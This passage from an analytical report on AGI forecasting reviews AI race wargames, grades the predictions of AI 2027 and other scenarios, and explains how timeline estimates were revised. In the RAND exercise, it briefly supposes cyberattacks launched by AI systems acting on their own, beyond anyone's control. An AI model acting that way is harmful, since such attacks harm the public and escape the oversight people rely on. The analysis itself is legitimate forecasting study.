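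*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes the patterns that facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Weak cybersecurity had a large effect on the games, and unexpected crises could change their direction. Good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

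These findings fit the theory that rivals struggle to trust each other's promises, but they are weak evidence about the real world. They come from the facilitators' experience, not a controlled comparison. The designers also decided how hard each technology would be to develop and how dangerous it would be. War in 3 games out of 10 would not mean that a real AI race has a 30 percent chance of ending in war.

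RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI also uses games. In the 2025 exercise "Robot Insurgency", players acted as senior American officials during a wave of cyberattacks. At first they did not know whether a foreign government, terrorists or AI systems acting on their own were responsible. Their choices depended heavily on whom they blamed, and they had few good options against AI that nobody controlled. The exercise suggests that an accident with AI could start a conflict if officials mistook it for a rival's attack. But all the players represented the United States, so the exercise could not show how Beijing would respond.

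A stronger design changes one thing at a time. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, did this with 580 players in a fictional crisis between nuclear powers. Some groups had a secret way to disrupt the enemy's nuclear command network, some learned that their own network was vulnerable, and others were given both conditions or neither. Fear about their own network did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons, but it encouraged some to automate decisions or hand them to lower-level commanders. Players who could disrupt the enemy's network were often too confident that the method would work, and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

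The game was about cyber weapons in general, not AGI, but it is relevant to whether a leader would trust an AI-enabled first strike. Fearon expects uncertainty to keep leaders from striking first, while the players' behaviour suggests that some would ignore it. But players may be bolder than a president would be because they face no real consequences.

Games can also influence scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues used wargames in writing *AI 2027*, so analysts should not count similar results from those games as independent support for the scenario.

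### How the dated predictions have turned out

*AI 2027* makes claims specific enough to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would happen between August 2027 and December 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay progress, and automated research to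 speed it up.

*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* is an outside reader's check of all 53 predictions in *AI 2027*. It rates 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 13 as only starting to come true, 4 as behind, and 9 as too early to test. It also compares Anthropic's Mythos to Agent-2, a powerful model that OpenBrain, a fictional company in the scenario, keeps from the public.

Some predictions were right for the wrong reasons. In the story, the leading company trains a model with 10^27 operations by late 2025 and prepares to use ten times more. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26, so at that company, at least, much of the progress that the story attributes to larger data centres came from better algorithms.

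The scenario's record on politics is thinner. Kokotajlo and colleagues put Chinese models about six months behind American ones, which is close to the measured lag. They also expected China to begin merging its AI companies' research into a national project in mid-2026, but in December Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were still releasing competing models. They did not foresee that the US government would use export controls to make an American company withdraw its best models.

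Other scenarios have done worse on the same questions. In CFG's "Plateau", AI progress slows further in late 2026 and investment dries up. In reality, progress sped up and the largest technology companies kept increasing their spending. CFG never presented "Plateau" as a prediction, so the mismatch counts against the scenario but not against CFG's forecasting skill.

In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight predictions from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and found three on track, one clearly wrong, and four undecided or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade. This error matters for the balance of power because Aschenbrenner expected the United States to keep a comfortable lead, which is harder if anyone can download a model only months behind the best.

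### Why the AI 2027 authors keep changing their dates

The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts several times. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The standard for a superhuman AI researcher is higher, because the company would have to prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

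| Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely single year, with medians somewhat later |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

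*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo had thought AI would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time before it could automate coding, but lowered this to one-year tasks after seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies, because it is unclear what time horizon full automation requires, or whether any finite one would be enough.

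The November revision rests largely on METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there, examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index of test scores, and since October 2025 they had gained about 29. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speed-up due to AI is therefore:

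1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this level of AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The result depends heavily on METR's estimates, which range from a 1.1-fold to a 2.9-fold speed-up in progress under different assumptions about how hard the test questions are. The same formula then gives a speed-up due to AI of 1.1 to 2.5 times, or from almost nothing to far more than the scenario predicted. METR also concluded that growth in training computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the evidence for this.

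These forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but the size of the changes shows how uncertain any single date is. A government that adjusted its plans to each new median would have slowed its preparations at the start of 2026 and sped them up by the end of the year.

### Whether a vivid story seems too likely

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but can make it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second event includes the first, so it cannot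 be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 percent for the detailed story and 0.14 percent for the simple one.

Thinking through several scenarios does not necessarily improve analysts' judgment. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts imagined different futures for a country and judged the probability of each. Their estimates often added up to more than 100 percent, because each future seemed more plausible once they had pictured it.

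The AGI scenarios are open to the same mistake. RAND's "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" depends on at least five assumptions: the United States stays ahead in AI, adoption pays for further investment, a technical lead brings power, allies cooperate, and AI remains under control. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33 percent (0.8^5). For a scenario with ten such assumptions, the chance would be 11 percent.

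Planners can also make the opposite mistake. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in a book about Pearl Harbor that "what looks strange is thought improbable" and so gets no serious consideration. A vivid scenario can correct this by making a strange possibility easier to imagine. Neither psychological study used stories about AI, so it is unclear which mistake is more common among readers of such stories. Planners could guard against both by estimating the chance of each assumption separately before reading the story.
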